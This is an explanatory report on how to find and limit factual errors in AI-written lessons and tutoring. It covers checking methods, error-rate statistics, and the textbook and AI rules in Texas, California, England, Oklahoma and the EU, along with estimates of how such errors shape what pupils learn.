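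## Finding errors before the material is used

A lesson with careful scope notes can still give a wrong date, and correcting the date after pupils have learned it only partly works. A publisher or school that wants to find it earlier can use a process with five steps:

1. Draft the lesson from a source that experts have already checked.
2. Split the draft into claims.
3. Run automatic checks on the claims.
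4. Have someone who knows the subject review the lesson.
5. Check a random sample of the finished material to estimate how many errors remain.

### Drafting from vetted lessons

Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lessons for schools in England, launched an AI lesson assistant called Aila in September 2024. *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, Oak's official record from that December, describes how it worked. A teacher entered a subject, an age group or a title, and the software searched a collection of Oak's expert-written lessons for similar ones. The teacher could base the new lesson on one of these, a step Oak calls content anchoring. GPT-4o then drafted the lesson in sections, from the learning outcome to the final quiz, and the teacher accepted or changed each section.

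A vetted source prevents many errors because the model can take a date or definition from it instead of recalling one. Mistakes in the source still get through, and so do mistakes in anything the model adds. The record lists adapting a lesson to the school's location as one of Aila's benefits. If a teacher asks to include a local mill in a lesson on the Industrial Revolution, the Oak lesson probably doesn't mention that mill. GPT-4o then has to supply the facts, and models often get local history wrong.

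Some lessons made with Aila have no close match in Oak National Academy's collection. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that teachers had used Aila for recent events, such as the 2024 American election, and for topics outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills. One teacher told Oak that they trusted Aila because it draws on Oak's lessons, but Oak promises only that Aila will do so "wherever possible".

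Oak's evaluations of Aila don't give an error rate. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) cites a government project in which drawing on a high-quality collection raised a model's accuracy from 67% to 92%. However, the project tested a different tool, and 92% would be much too low for a textbook.

An independent trial of Aila with 464 primary teachers in autumn 2025 measured time and quality but not errors. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* (2026) reports that teachers using Aila saved about 49 minutes a week. On its project page, the foundation adds that the Aila group's resources were no worse than the comparison group's.

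This is weak evidence about accuracy. Teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons, so many of the resources may not have involved Aila. The comparison group could use other AI tools. The foundation warns that teachers still need to check AI material for accuracy.

### Splitting the draft into claims

Splitting sentences into separate claims makes false details harder to overlook, though it doesn't remove them. In the invented biology lesson, the false statement about the left ventricle's wall is a short clause in a sentence whose main point is true. A reader who checks only the main point will approve the sentence. When the clause is a separate claim, the reader has to judge whether it is true.

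The list of claims should cover the whole lesson, including image labels, the answer key and every quiz option, since an option meant to be wrong may be right.

Splitting text into claims can also introduce mistakes. If a model shortens the true sentence "In the northern hemisphere, days are longest in June" to "Days are longest in June", it creates a false alarm, because the shortened claim is wrong for the southern hemisphere. If the model leaves a false clause off the list of claims, nobody will check it. A second pass that matches every sentence to at least one claim catches some of these omissions.

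Omissions go unnoticed because they aren't in the text. The person preparing the list can add the points the lesson should cover and the conclusions a typical pupil would draw, so that the later checks include them.

### Automatic checks

A program can recalculate an answer key or run the code in a computing lesson. A language model can compare a claim with the source lesson, look it up on the web or search the draft for contradictions. These checks are good at catching miscalculations, wrong dates and quiz answers that don't match the lesson. They are less likely to catch a mistake that the checking model would also make or that appears in its sources.

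Oak uses a language model to score Aila's lessons on 24 benchmarks, including whether answers to questions are factual. Clark and colleagues ran it on 4,985 lessons but compared its scores with teachers' scores on only one benchmark, how close a quiz's wrong answers are to the right one. On 311 quiz questions, the model and the teacher gave the same score out of five 19% of the time. Clearer instructions raised this to 27%.

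Clark, Henkel and colleagues break these results down by score in *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*. With the clearer instructions, the model found most of the weak questions, giving the lowest score to 78% of those that teachers had scored lowest. But most of its lowest scores were false alarms, since teachers agreed with only 22% of them. It may do better on facts, which are less subjective than the difficulty of a quiz, but this test can't show that.

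In late 2024, Oak also used the same version of GPT-4o to write and score lessons. If that model had learned a wrong date, it might both write the date and approve it. A checker from a different developer would be better.

Aila has another automatic check, which looks for unsafe content such as encouragement of violence. It doesn't test whether claims are true, so a lesson that dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991 would pass.

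### Two tests of AI checkers on research papers

Research papers provide better measurements of AI checkers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on published papers about AI. The model first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictory figures, then reviewed its list to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed that 263 (83%) were real.

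To measure what the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped write. The checker found 60% of them. It did somewhat better on mathematics (67%) than on ordinary text (56%), although with so few planted mistakes the difference may be due to chance.

Without web search, the checker found that one paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. A wrong population figure in a geography lesson would be a similar mistake. The checker also proposed a correct fix for 76% of the mistakes it identified, which is useful, but a person should still approve each change to a lesson.

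Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several general models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models often found different ones. A publisher with money for three checks should therefore use three different models.

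The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some that didn't match a planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, but a person would have to read them all to find out.

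Lessons should be easier to check than research papers in some ways. School facts appear in many reliable texts, and a checker with web search can look them up. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too basic to challenge the models, and many lesson errors, such as wrong dates, are probably similar. Newer models may also find more errors than the models in these tests did.

But false alarms could be a bigger problem in lessons. In papers where the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, Bianchi and colleagues counted 263 real mistakes and 53 false alarms. If the same amount of lesson text contained a tenth as many real mistakes but caused as many false alarms, about 26 flags would be right and 53 would be wrong. A busy teacher might start ignoring the flags if only about a third of them were right.

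Omissions may be even harder to catch in lessons than in psychology papers. Those papers follow conventions about what to report, so a careful reviewer knows what to look for. Lessons have no similar convention, so a checker may not notice when a passage on the Fifteenth Amendment leaves out what Southern states did next. The list of points to cover helps because the checker can look for each one.

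### Expert review

An expert should read the whole lesson, with the flagged claims and their sources alongside. Experts can dismiss false alarms, notice misleading omissions and judge whether a simplification will cause trouble later. They will miss some errors because they are tired or rushed, and others because they hold the same false beliefs. Many psychologists, for example, believe the wrong definition of statistical significance.

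The teacher who requested the lesson may not be the right reviewer. In the Aila trial, teachers who were new or less confident in their subject benefited most, and teachers found the tool particularly useful for unfamiliar topics. These teachers may not notice a false claim, as Urquhart acknowledges for Oak in *Choosing AI for your school?* (2026). A colleague who teaches the subject would be a better reviewer, if the school has one with time to do it.

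### Estimating what two reviewers missed

If two experts review the same material separately, the overlap between the errors they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Suppose that reviewer A finds a errors, reviewer B finds b, and c errors are on both lists. A found c of the b errors on B's list, which suggests that A finds a share c/b of all errors. If the total number of errors is N, then a = N × c/b, so:

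N = ab/c

The reviewers found a + b − c different errors between them. Subtracting this from the total gives the number still undiscovered:

ab/c − (a + b − c) = (a − c)(b − c)/c

If reviewer A finds 30 errors, reviewer B finds 24, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36. Together they found 34, so about two remain. Multiplying the 10 errors only A found by the 4 only B found, then dividing by the 20 they both found, also gives 2.

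The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. This assumption fails when the reviewers share blind spots, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the material contains another 14 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because both learned the same wrong definitions at university. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be two, but 16 errors would remain.

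The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely hard for both reviewers to find. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each easy one and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer would find 23 errors, and about 19 would be on both lists. The formula would give an estimate of about one remaining error, when the real number would be about 13.

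Litvak's results show the same effect in AI checkers. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but all 11 missed the same seven.

The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers find few of the same errors. This happens when a historian and a biologist each concentrate on their own subject, or when two reviewers list different quibbles. The reviewers should read all the material with equal care and agree on which items are real errors before they use the formula. Even then, if they have similar training, the result is best treated as a minimum.

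A publisher can also estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in a lesson before review. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, they probably find about 80% of the real errors that are equally hard to spot. The publisher then has to remove all 20 before releasing the lesson.

### Sampling the finished material

After the corrections, someone should check a random sample of claims from the finished material. Sampling removes few errors because most claims go unchecked, but it directly measures the remaining error rate.

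A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a share p of all claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Claims checked, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
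|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 430 | 0.7% (top of the textbook range) |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% (bottom of the textbook range) |

To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a reviewer would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors. That is 15 lessons of 200 claims each, and at two minutes per claim it would take 100 hours. No teacher could do that for a worksheet, but a publisher could do it for a course that thousands of pupils will use.

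Accurate material can fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit, a sample of 3,000 claims has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. Finding one error raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the publisher would need about 4,700 claims to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The publisher should choose the sample size in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good makes the bound unreliable.

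The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker finds only 60% of errors, as Bianchi and colleagues' did, the bound rises to 5/n, and the publisher would need 5,000 clean claims instead of 3,000.

Errors cluster within lessons, so the publisher learns more about a course by checking ten claims from each of 300 lessons than by checking every claim from 15 lessons. Checking claims that the model was unsure of is a good way to find errors, but a sample of only those claims would overstate the error rate. Sampling claims also misses omissions, so the publisher has to read some lessons in full to look for them.

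### Material a model writes live for one pupil

An AI tutor writes each reply only a few seconds before the pupil reads it, so there is no time to split it into claims, send it to an expert and wait for corrections. Teachers in the British tutoring trial approved every message, but this would be impractical for a large service. Reviewing a million messages a day at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours a day, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

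A company can instead test the tutor before launch on a large sample of conversations. The 3/n bound then applies to messages, provided the conversations resemble those pupils will have. Clark, Benton and colleagues found that this resemblance is hard to achieve. Lessons that Aila produced without a teacher's input were the most suitable for school, because teachers' requests could steer the model away from the curriculum. Tests should therefore include real conversations where possible, and the company has to repeat the tests when it changes the model or its instructions.

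The company can also give the tutor less opportunity to make mistakes by supplying the right answer, as the platform in the British trial did. For common questions, it can have experts write or approve explanations in advance, so that part of the tutor's output can be reviewed in the ordinary way.

A second model can also review each message before the student sees it. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes feedback and another approves it or has it rewritten. The reviewing model checks whether the feedback misreads the student's work, contradicts itself or conflicts with known facts, and scores its teaching quality.

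Researchers compared several reviewing models with human experts at checking feedback on computer science assignments. The model that was best at detecting hallucinations agreed with the experts on 86% of labels, compared with a human average of 90%. Most of the feedback contained no hallucinations, so a reviewer that approved everything would also have agreed with the experts often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.43 for the model and 0.70 for the human experts.

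Even 0.43 may be too favourable. While they worked, the experts could see hallucination labels from two AI models, including the one that later scored best. The study also didn't send any feedback to students. An automatic reviewer like this is worth having because it can stop some errors with little effort, but it can't be the only safeguard.

Errors missed before sending will reach pupils, so the company also needs to check messages after sending them. If it checks 100 randomly chosen messages a day for 30 days and finds no errors, it can conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 messages contain one, assuming the checkers miss nothing. When it finds an error, it can search its logs for similar messages and send a correction to every pupil who received one.

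## What laws and official standards require

Legal accuracy requirements are stricter for textbooks than for worksheets written by AI models. Texas and California require publishers to supply accurate textbooks and correct the mistakes that reviewers find. Rules for AI in schools mostly require someone to supervise the tool, and hardly any mention how often it is wrong.

### Textbooks in Texas

Texas law requires a publisher to guarantee that every copy it sells is free from factual error and to certify this in an affidavit when it signs its contract (FindLaw, 2024). An amendment to that section took effect in September 2025 (Counsel Stack, *Duties of Publishers and Manufacturers*, 2026), but the state board's current rules still make accuracy a condition of approval.

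The Texas Education Agency's *Chapter 67. State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026) allows the state board to approve only material without factual errors. It defines these as verified mistakes of fact and any other mistake that would hinder learning, such as a serious error in grammar. A panel of at least three people, such as experienced teachers and professors, reviews the material after training that covers how to identify factual errors. Texans then have 60 days to comment, and the state publishes any errors they allege.

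Probably no textbook meets that standard. An 800-page school book with 30 claims a page makes 24,000 claims, so even at an error rate of 0.05%, the low end of the estimated range for published textbooks, it would contain about 12 errors. In practice, the law requires errors to be corrected once somebody finds them.

Under the penalty rule in the Texas State Board of Education's *Text of Proposed Amendment to 19 TAC*, a publisher avoids a penalty for selling a book with an error if it corrects the error within 60 days of learning about it. The publisher must change any online version, send corrections to schools that have the book and stop distributing uncorrected copies. If the state identified an error before the book reached schools and the publisher still failed to fix it, the penalty is $5,000 per error. The Texas Education Agency's *19 TAC Chapter 66* still lists the penalty rule, though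 the wording in force may differ from the proposed text.

Under this version, an error that appears in both the student and teacher editions counts once, which addresses publishers' complaint about double counting in 1992. The board must also consider the pupils' age, so a reasonable simplification for young children might not count as an error.

Fines alone may not worry a large publisher. Manzo (1999), in *States Setting Strategies To Reduce Mistakes in Textbooks*, reported that Texas had fined publishers $60,000 the previous autumn, when the state was about to spend almost $500 million on textbooks in a year. Losing state approval could cost a publisher much more, because school districts can't use certain state funds to buy a product that the board has removed from its approved list. The board can remove a product if the publisher breaks state textbook law.

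Publishers also need the board's approval for corrections. KRGV's *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum* describes the many separate requests this required for Bluebonnet. The agency posts each proposed change for at least 30 days before the board can approve it. This makes it harder for a publisher to introduce new mistakes, but it leaves pupils with a known mistake for at least a month.

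The approval system is designed for finished texts that reviewers can read. If an approved course included an AI tutor, the tutor would generate replies that no panel had seen. The rules on updates cover online products "for which all users receive the same updates", but a tutor's replies differ from pupil to pupil.

### California's review and its new accuracy law

California's state board adopts materials only up to eighth grade. The California Department of Education's *2026 ELA/ELD Follow-up Adoption ITS* invites publishers to submit reading and English programmes and requires every aspect of a programme to be accurate, including its terminology. Panels of teachers and subject experts review the programmes, and publishers can't change the text during the review unless the board tells them to.

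When California's board adopts a programme, it can require the publisher to fix a small number of errors. The California Department of Education says these can include mislabelled pictures, simple factual errors and miscalculations. Once the department has checked the revised material, publishers have 60 days to supply the final printed version (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 5 § 9525*, 2008). After that, they can revise the content only about once every two years, so an error found late could stay in the official version longer than in Texas.

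Cathy Barkett, a California official, told Manzo that a new teacher may not spot an error in a textbook and that an experienced one has to take time to clarify it. A panel of mathematicians had just found errors on 50 pages of one 200-page textbook. Barkett's point is a good reason to check books before teachers get them. It applies equally to AI worksheets, but the rules for those usually rely on the teacher to catch errors.

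State review covers only part of what pupils read, because districts can use materials the state hasn't adopted and choose their own for high schools. Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 715 has covered instructional materials whether or not any board has adopted them. The California Department of Education's *Management Bulletin* (2026) reprints the law's requirement that these materials "shall be factually accurate". The law also requires teachers' own instruction to be accurate.

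The accuracy rule doesn't mention AI, but it very probably covers AI-written worksheets. The California Department of Education's *Instructional Materials FAQ* quotes a definition of instructional materials that includes all materials designed for pupils and teachers to use as a learning resource, and names lesson plans as one kind of technology-based material. The definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the materials. However, it comes from another part of the education code, so a court could read the term more narrowly in the accuracy rule. Even then, a teacher who taught from a false worksheet could break the rule on instruction. "Teacher instruction" has no legal definition, but the California Assembly Education Committee's *AB 2615* interprets it broadly.

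AB 715 is mainly a law against discrimination. The state can order corrective action, withhold money from a district or make a supplier refund its fees if material is discriminatory, but not merely because it contains a factual error, such as a wrong date. People can go to court over a breach of the accuracy rule, but the section that allows this is about discrimination complaints, so it is unclear what a parent could win over an ordinary error.

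The American Civil Liberties Union and the California Teachers Association objected that "factually accurate" was too vague, according to the law firm AALRR's *AB 715 and SB 48 Address Antisemitism and Discrimination in Schools*. The objection has some force because the accuracy rule has no exception for simplifications, so a strict reader could apply it to a worksheet that says electrons orbit the nucleus. LegiScan's *CA AB2615* (2026) shows that a bill to revise the rules on teaching and materials went back to an Assembly committee on 28 May, and lists no later action.

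### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated on 19 January 2026, describes what AI products need to be considered safe for English schools. It is guidance for suppliers and schools, not a law, but it refers to several laws they must follow. Its list of educational uses begins with tools that create lesson plans and presentations.

Many of the standards, including those on harmful content and mental health, apply only to products that pupils use. A tool that writes lessons for teachers still has to meet others, and these have the most bearing on accuracy:

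- **Testing.** Suppliers should test the product with a realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions for safety before release. The product should "consistently perform as intended".
- **Governance.** Suppliers should assess the product's risks and have a formal process for complaints about safety.
- **Manipulation.** The product should not mislead or flatter users, and should not portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence".

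None of these sets a maximum error rate. Whether a product performs as intended depends on what its supplier says it is for. A tool sold as a source of accurate lessons would fail if one lesson in ten had a wrong date, but the same tool might pass if its supplier promised only first drafts for teachers to check. The department expects suppliers to support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", so a supplier that advertised 99% accuracy should be able to show how it measured that.

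The ban on unjustified confidence comes close to a calibration requirement, because a model that states a guess in the same tone as a well-known fact conveys more confidence than it should. But the department lists unjustified confidence alongside tactics such as threats and pressure to conform, so it may have been thinking of persuasion. It also doesn't say how to measure confidence.

Another standard limits how an AI tutor can express uncertainty. The department wants pupil-facing products to avoid phrases such as "I think" so that pupils don't treat software as a person. A tutor could instead write "this date needs checking", which is probably clearer.

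Products for pupils should also record prompts and responses. The department wants these logs mainly for safeguarding, but a supplier could use them to find everyone who received a false statement. The logging standard doesn't cover lesson tools that only teachers use. If a supplier discovers that such a tool has been giving a wrong date, it may have no record of which worksheets contain the error.

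These standards do not cover printed books, even those drafted by a model, and England, unlike Texas and California, has no official process for approving textbooks. A publisher could therefore print an AI-written textbook in England without meeting the standards or getting official approval.

### American rules for AI in schools

FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills about AI in teaching across 27 American states, 11 of which had become law by 10 June. Many are about teaching pupils how AI works. Idaho, Maryland and Virginia told their education departments to write guidance that school districts must reflect in their own policies. Maryland's law also supports evaluating and certifying AI tools, which could include testing their accuracy if the state chooses.

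The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (Senate Bill 1734) requires an educator or authorised school employee to review AI output before anyone uses it for teaching, feedback or assessment. School employees remain responsible for decisions based on AI and can't pass that responsibility to the vendor. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, its effective date was 1 July, and FutureEd lists it as enacted.

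Oklahoma's act relies on teachers to review material, while Texas textbook law makes the seller guarantee accuracy. Oklahoma's approach makes some sense because the teacher knows the class and decides what to hand out. But the act doesn't say what a review involves or set a penalty for skipping one. A teacher who reads a worksheet in a minute may comply with the law and still miss a wrong date.

The review requirement is also hard to apply to AI tutors. Read literally, it requires a school employee to approve every message before a pupil sees it, which is impractical for a large service. Schools will probably settle for looser supervision unless the state insists on the literal reading.

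*Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a template from the education policy group ExcelinEd, comes closer to an accuracy standard. States can adopt it, but it has no legal force of its own. It would require companies to have "defined metrics for monitoring accuracy, bias and error rates" and to give schools a yearly summary of the results and any corrective action. It sets no maximum error rate, but schools could use the summaries to compare products if the companies counted errors the same way.

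ExcelinEd's policy covers only tools that teach pupils directly. It excludes platforms that only teachers use to plan lessons, although one inaccurate worksheet from such a platform can reach a whole class. ExcelinEd may have reasoned that a teacher would check the worksheet first, but the research on planted errors and on checking marks gives little reason to rely on that check.

### The EU AI Act

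The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest duties for uses it lists as high-risk. In education, the list covers deciding who is admitted, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive and monitoring tests for cheating, but not the writing of lessons.

An AI tutor that also marks answers may be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluations that steer a student's later learning. The developer would have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the accuracy figures in the product's instructions. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for lessons or marking. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

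### The same wrong date from three sources

Suppose a history worksheet dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991. The duties that follow depend on who made it and where.

| Rules | A teacher made it with a chatbot | A vendor's lesson tool wrote it | A publisher sold it as part of a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No accuracy duty in the textbook rules | Unclear whether the seller's guarantee applies | If the state adopted the course, correct the date within 60 days or risk a penalty |
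| California | Must be accurate, but no set correction process | Must be accurate, but no set correction process | Must be accurate, with state review if the publisher seeks adoption |
| England | Standards apply to the chatbot if its supplier offers it for school use | Supplier should test the tool and have a complaints process | Not covered if printed |
| Oklahoma | A school employee must review it before use | A school employee must review it before use | Probably not covered if printed |
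| ExcelinEd's model policy | Not covered | Not covered if only teachers use the tool | Not covered if printed |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk unless the tool also evaluates pupils | Not high-risk |

The vendor's position in Texas is unclear because the law covers "each copy of instructional material sold". That includes finished worksheets, but a company that sells access to a tool may argue that it sold software and the teacher made the worksheet. Even if the guarantee applies, the penalty rule covers only materials that the state board has adopted.

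The clearest gap in Texas's requirements is in teachers' worksheets. Districts can review the materials that teachers use, but according to FindLaw's *Local Review of Classroom Instructional Material* (2024), the review covers only whether they correspond to the adopted course and are demanding enough, so a worksheet with a wrong date could pass. Districts can review each subject or grade in a school no more than once a year.

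School rules also don't cover a pupil who asks a free chatbot for help at home. Nobody at the school sees the answer, and if it is wrong, the company that runs the chatbot may never find out.

In Oklahoma, someone other than the vendor is responsible for errors, although the vendor is best able to fix them. A teacher can correct one worksheet but can't stop the tool from giving the same wrong date to other schools. The vendor can, but the act doesn't require it to. A school's contract could require the vendor to investigate reported errors, fix them by a deadline and tell every school that may have received them. The deadline would have to be much shorter than the 60 days Texas gives publishers, because a class may finish with a worksheet on the day the teacher makes it.

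## Estimating harm and setting requirements

A school that wants an error limit in its contract needs a number, and the right number depends on how much harm the errors would do. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

Lasting false beliefs = errors × readers × uptake × share not corrected

Each false claim that a pupil still believes after any correction counts as one lasting false belief. Partial corrections count as fractions, so two pupils who each rely on an error half as often as before together count as one lasting false belief. Some errors matter more than others, so a further step multiplies each error's count by a severity weight.

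### A course with 50,000 readers

Suppose a model writes a science course containing 2,000 claims, enough to fill about 67 illustrated pages. After all checking, 0.5% of the claims are still false, and 50,000 pupils study the course.

1. The course contains 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 errors.
2. Pupils read an error 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 times.
3. They fail to notice it 85% of the time, or 425,000 times.
4. They learn half of the errors they miss, which makes 212,500 false beliefs.
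5. Corrections remove 28% of these and leave 153,000.

That is about three lasting false beliefs per pupil. The inputs are not equally reliable.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | Measured | A publisher can count them |
| Readers | 50,000 | Measured | A publisher knows its sales or log-ins |
| Residual error rate | 0.5% | Borrowed | Upper part of the textbook range, until the publisher samples the course |
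| Errors that readers miss | 85% | Borrowed | Adults and college students using a statistics chatbot |
| Missed errors that readers learn | 50% | Assumed | A guess |
| False beliefs corrected | 28% | Partly assumed | 40% of pupils hear a correction (assumed), which removes 70% of the influence (borrowed) |

Multiplying 85% by 50% gives an uptake of 42.5%. This is below the middle estimate of 55% from the statistics experiment, which seems right for a course where pupils read many facts only in passing.

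The 28% may be slightly high. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, 161 students answered questions about blood flow, read explanations and then answered similar questions. They corrected 61% to 66% of the wrong answers they had been unsure of, but only 36% to 40% of those they had been confident about. If explanations like these reached 40% of pupils, they would remove 14% to 26% of the false beliefs, leaving 156,000 to 182,000. Some of the students' mistakes came from everyday intuition, such as the idea that blood slows down in a narrow vessel as cars do on a narrow road, and a wrong date should be easier to correct than those.

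### Which input matters most

Doubling the errors, the readers or the uptake doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. This table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Lasting false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual error rate | 0.05% to 1% | 15,300 to 306,000 |
| False beliefs corrected | 90% to none | 21,250 to 212,500 |
| Uptake | 30% to 85% | 108,000 to 306,000 |

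The error rate matters most. It varies by a factor of 20 between the best textbooks and GPT-5 with web search, and it is the input that a publisher can both measure and reduce. The number of readers changes the total even more, from 92 lasting false beliefs in a class of 30 to 153,000 in this estimate, but the average stays at about three per pupil.

The total ranges from 1,500, if all three inputs in the table are at their best, to 850,000, if all are at their worst. The figure of 153,000 is therefore too uncertain to use as a forecast, but it is useful for comparing options such as better checking and better correction.

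The large benefit of correction shown in the table depends on somebody finding the errors. If the publisher found all ten errors and told every pupil, about 64,000 lasting false beliefs would remain. If it found only five, about 138,000 would remain. Halving the number of errors before publication would leave 76,500.

The average of three per pupil also hides differences between pupils. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied university students who learned game theory with help from GPT-4o. Of 158 students, 47 mainly copied its answers and only 24 mainly corrected its mistakes. Students who knew more beforehand or came from higher-ranked universities were more likely to try problems first, check the answers or correct them.

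These figures describe students' habits, not the share of errors they caught, because a student could correct GPT-4o only when it was wrong. They still suggest that uptake is higher among weaker students. If uptake were 30% among well-prepared students and 85% among the least prepared, the same course would leave each well-prepared student with about two false beliefs and each of the least prepared with about six.

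### Weighting errors by severity

A wrong publication date and a wrong instruction for diluting acid each count as one error, but only the second can burn somebody. Exam regulators already grade errors by their consequences. Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator in England, uses three categories:

- Category 1 errors can make a question impossible to answer meaningfully, or impossible to mark fairly.
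- Category 2 errors can cause pupils or markers difficulty.
- Category 3 errors don't affect pupils' answers or results.

Exam boards reported 72 errors in question papers for England's main school exams in summer 2025. Of these, 17 were in category 1, 40 in category 2 and 15 in category 3. A simple count would give a misprint that affected nobody the same weight as an unanswerable question.

Ofqual fined the exam board Cambridge OCR £270,000 for 12 errors in physics papers and mark schemes that went to more than 14,000 students. According to Ofqual's *Undertaking and notices of monetary penalty and costs recovery*, the errors and the way the board managed them affected the results of 40 candidates. The fine works out at £22,500 per error, several times the $5,000 in Texas's penalty rule for textbooks.

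Lessons need different categories because most of the harm comes from what pupils learn rather than from lost marks. A workable scheme gives a weight of 1 to an error in an incidental fact, such as a scientist's birth year. An error in a core concept, something the lesson is meant to teach, gets a weight of 5 because later lessons build on that concept. Errors in answer keys and safety-critical content get a weight of 50.

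Answer keys are in the top group because a wrong key leads pupils who were right to think they were wrong, and reinforces the mistake of those who chose the false answer. The weights are value judgements. A school that thinks a wrong key is only ten times as bad as a wrong birth year should use 10, and its limits would change accordingly.

### One textbook or a lesson for every pupil

A textbook that 50,000 pupils share has one master copy to correct, but correcting it can still be slow and expensive. When Texas asked to correct its Bluebonnet lessons, the state board postponed the vote, and The Texas Tribune reported that the existing materials would stay in place until the board approved the changes. The board approved them about four weeks later, by nine votes to six. The Tribune also reported that replacing the materials will cost just under $5 per pupil in the affected schools, and that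 the state has changed its contracts so that vendors will pay for future errors.

Corrections can introduce new errors. In June 2026, Texas's State Board of Education (2026) had a motion before it to require certain publishers to finish their corrections, and fix any newly introduced errors, before distribution or by 31 July.

Now suppose the model writes a separate version of the course for each pupil at the same error rate. Pupils would still read an error 500,000 times, but there would be no common copy to correct. If every pupil's errors were different, checkers would have to find each one separately, and hardly any corrections would reach pupils. With no corrections at all, 212,500 false beliefs would last, 39% more than with the shared book.

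In practice, a model probably repeats many of its errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far copies of the same model go wrong on the same forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. Ten copies were therefore worth about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters:

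10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Switching to another company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But forecasting can overstate how similar the models' errors are, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader form of this problem, which is that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that half the questions are hard, and that two models each answer every easy question and 80% of the hard ones correctly. Each model is right 90% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 2%, although neither model influences the other.

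Stronger evidence comes from which wrong answers the models choose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Tempting wrong options could explain part of this agreement, as they would with human pupils. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.

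A pupil who asks a second chatbot to confirm a doubtful claim may get the same false answer, and so may a publisher that uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Repeated errors are easy to trace if a company keeps logs, because one search can find them all. Records therefore matter more for individual lessons than for printed books.

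### What pupils gain, and what they would otherwise use

An estimate should count benefits as well as false beliefs, because otherwise giving pupils nothing to read would look best. The best recent measurement of benefits is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 2,383 adults on questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help.

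AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The researchers had defined equivalence as a difference of less than 4.09 percentage points either way. The average gain with AI was 0.58 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points lower to 1.03 points higher. AI tutoring added 6.15 points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27.

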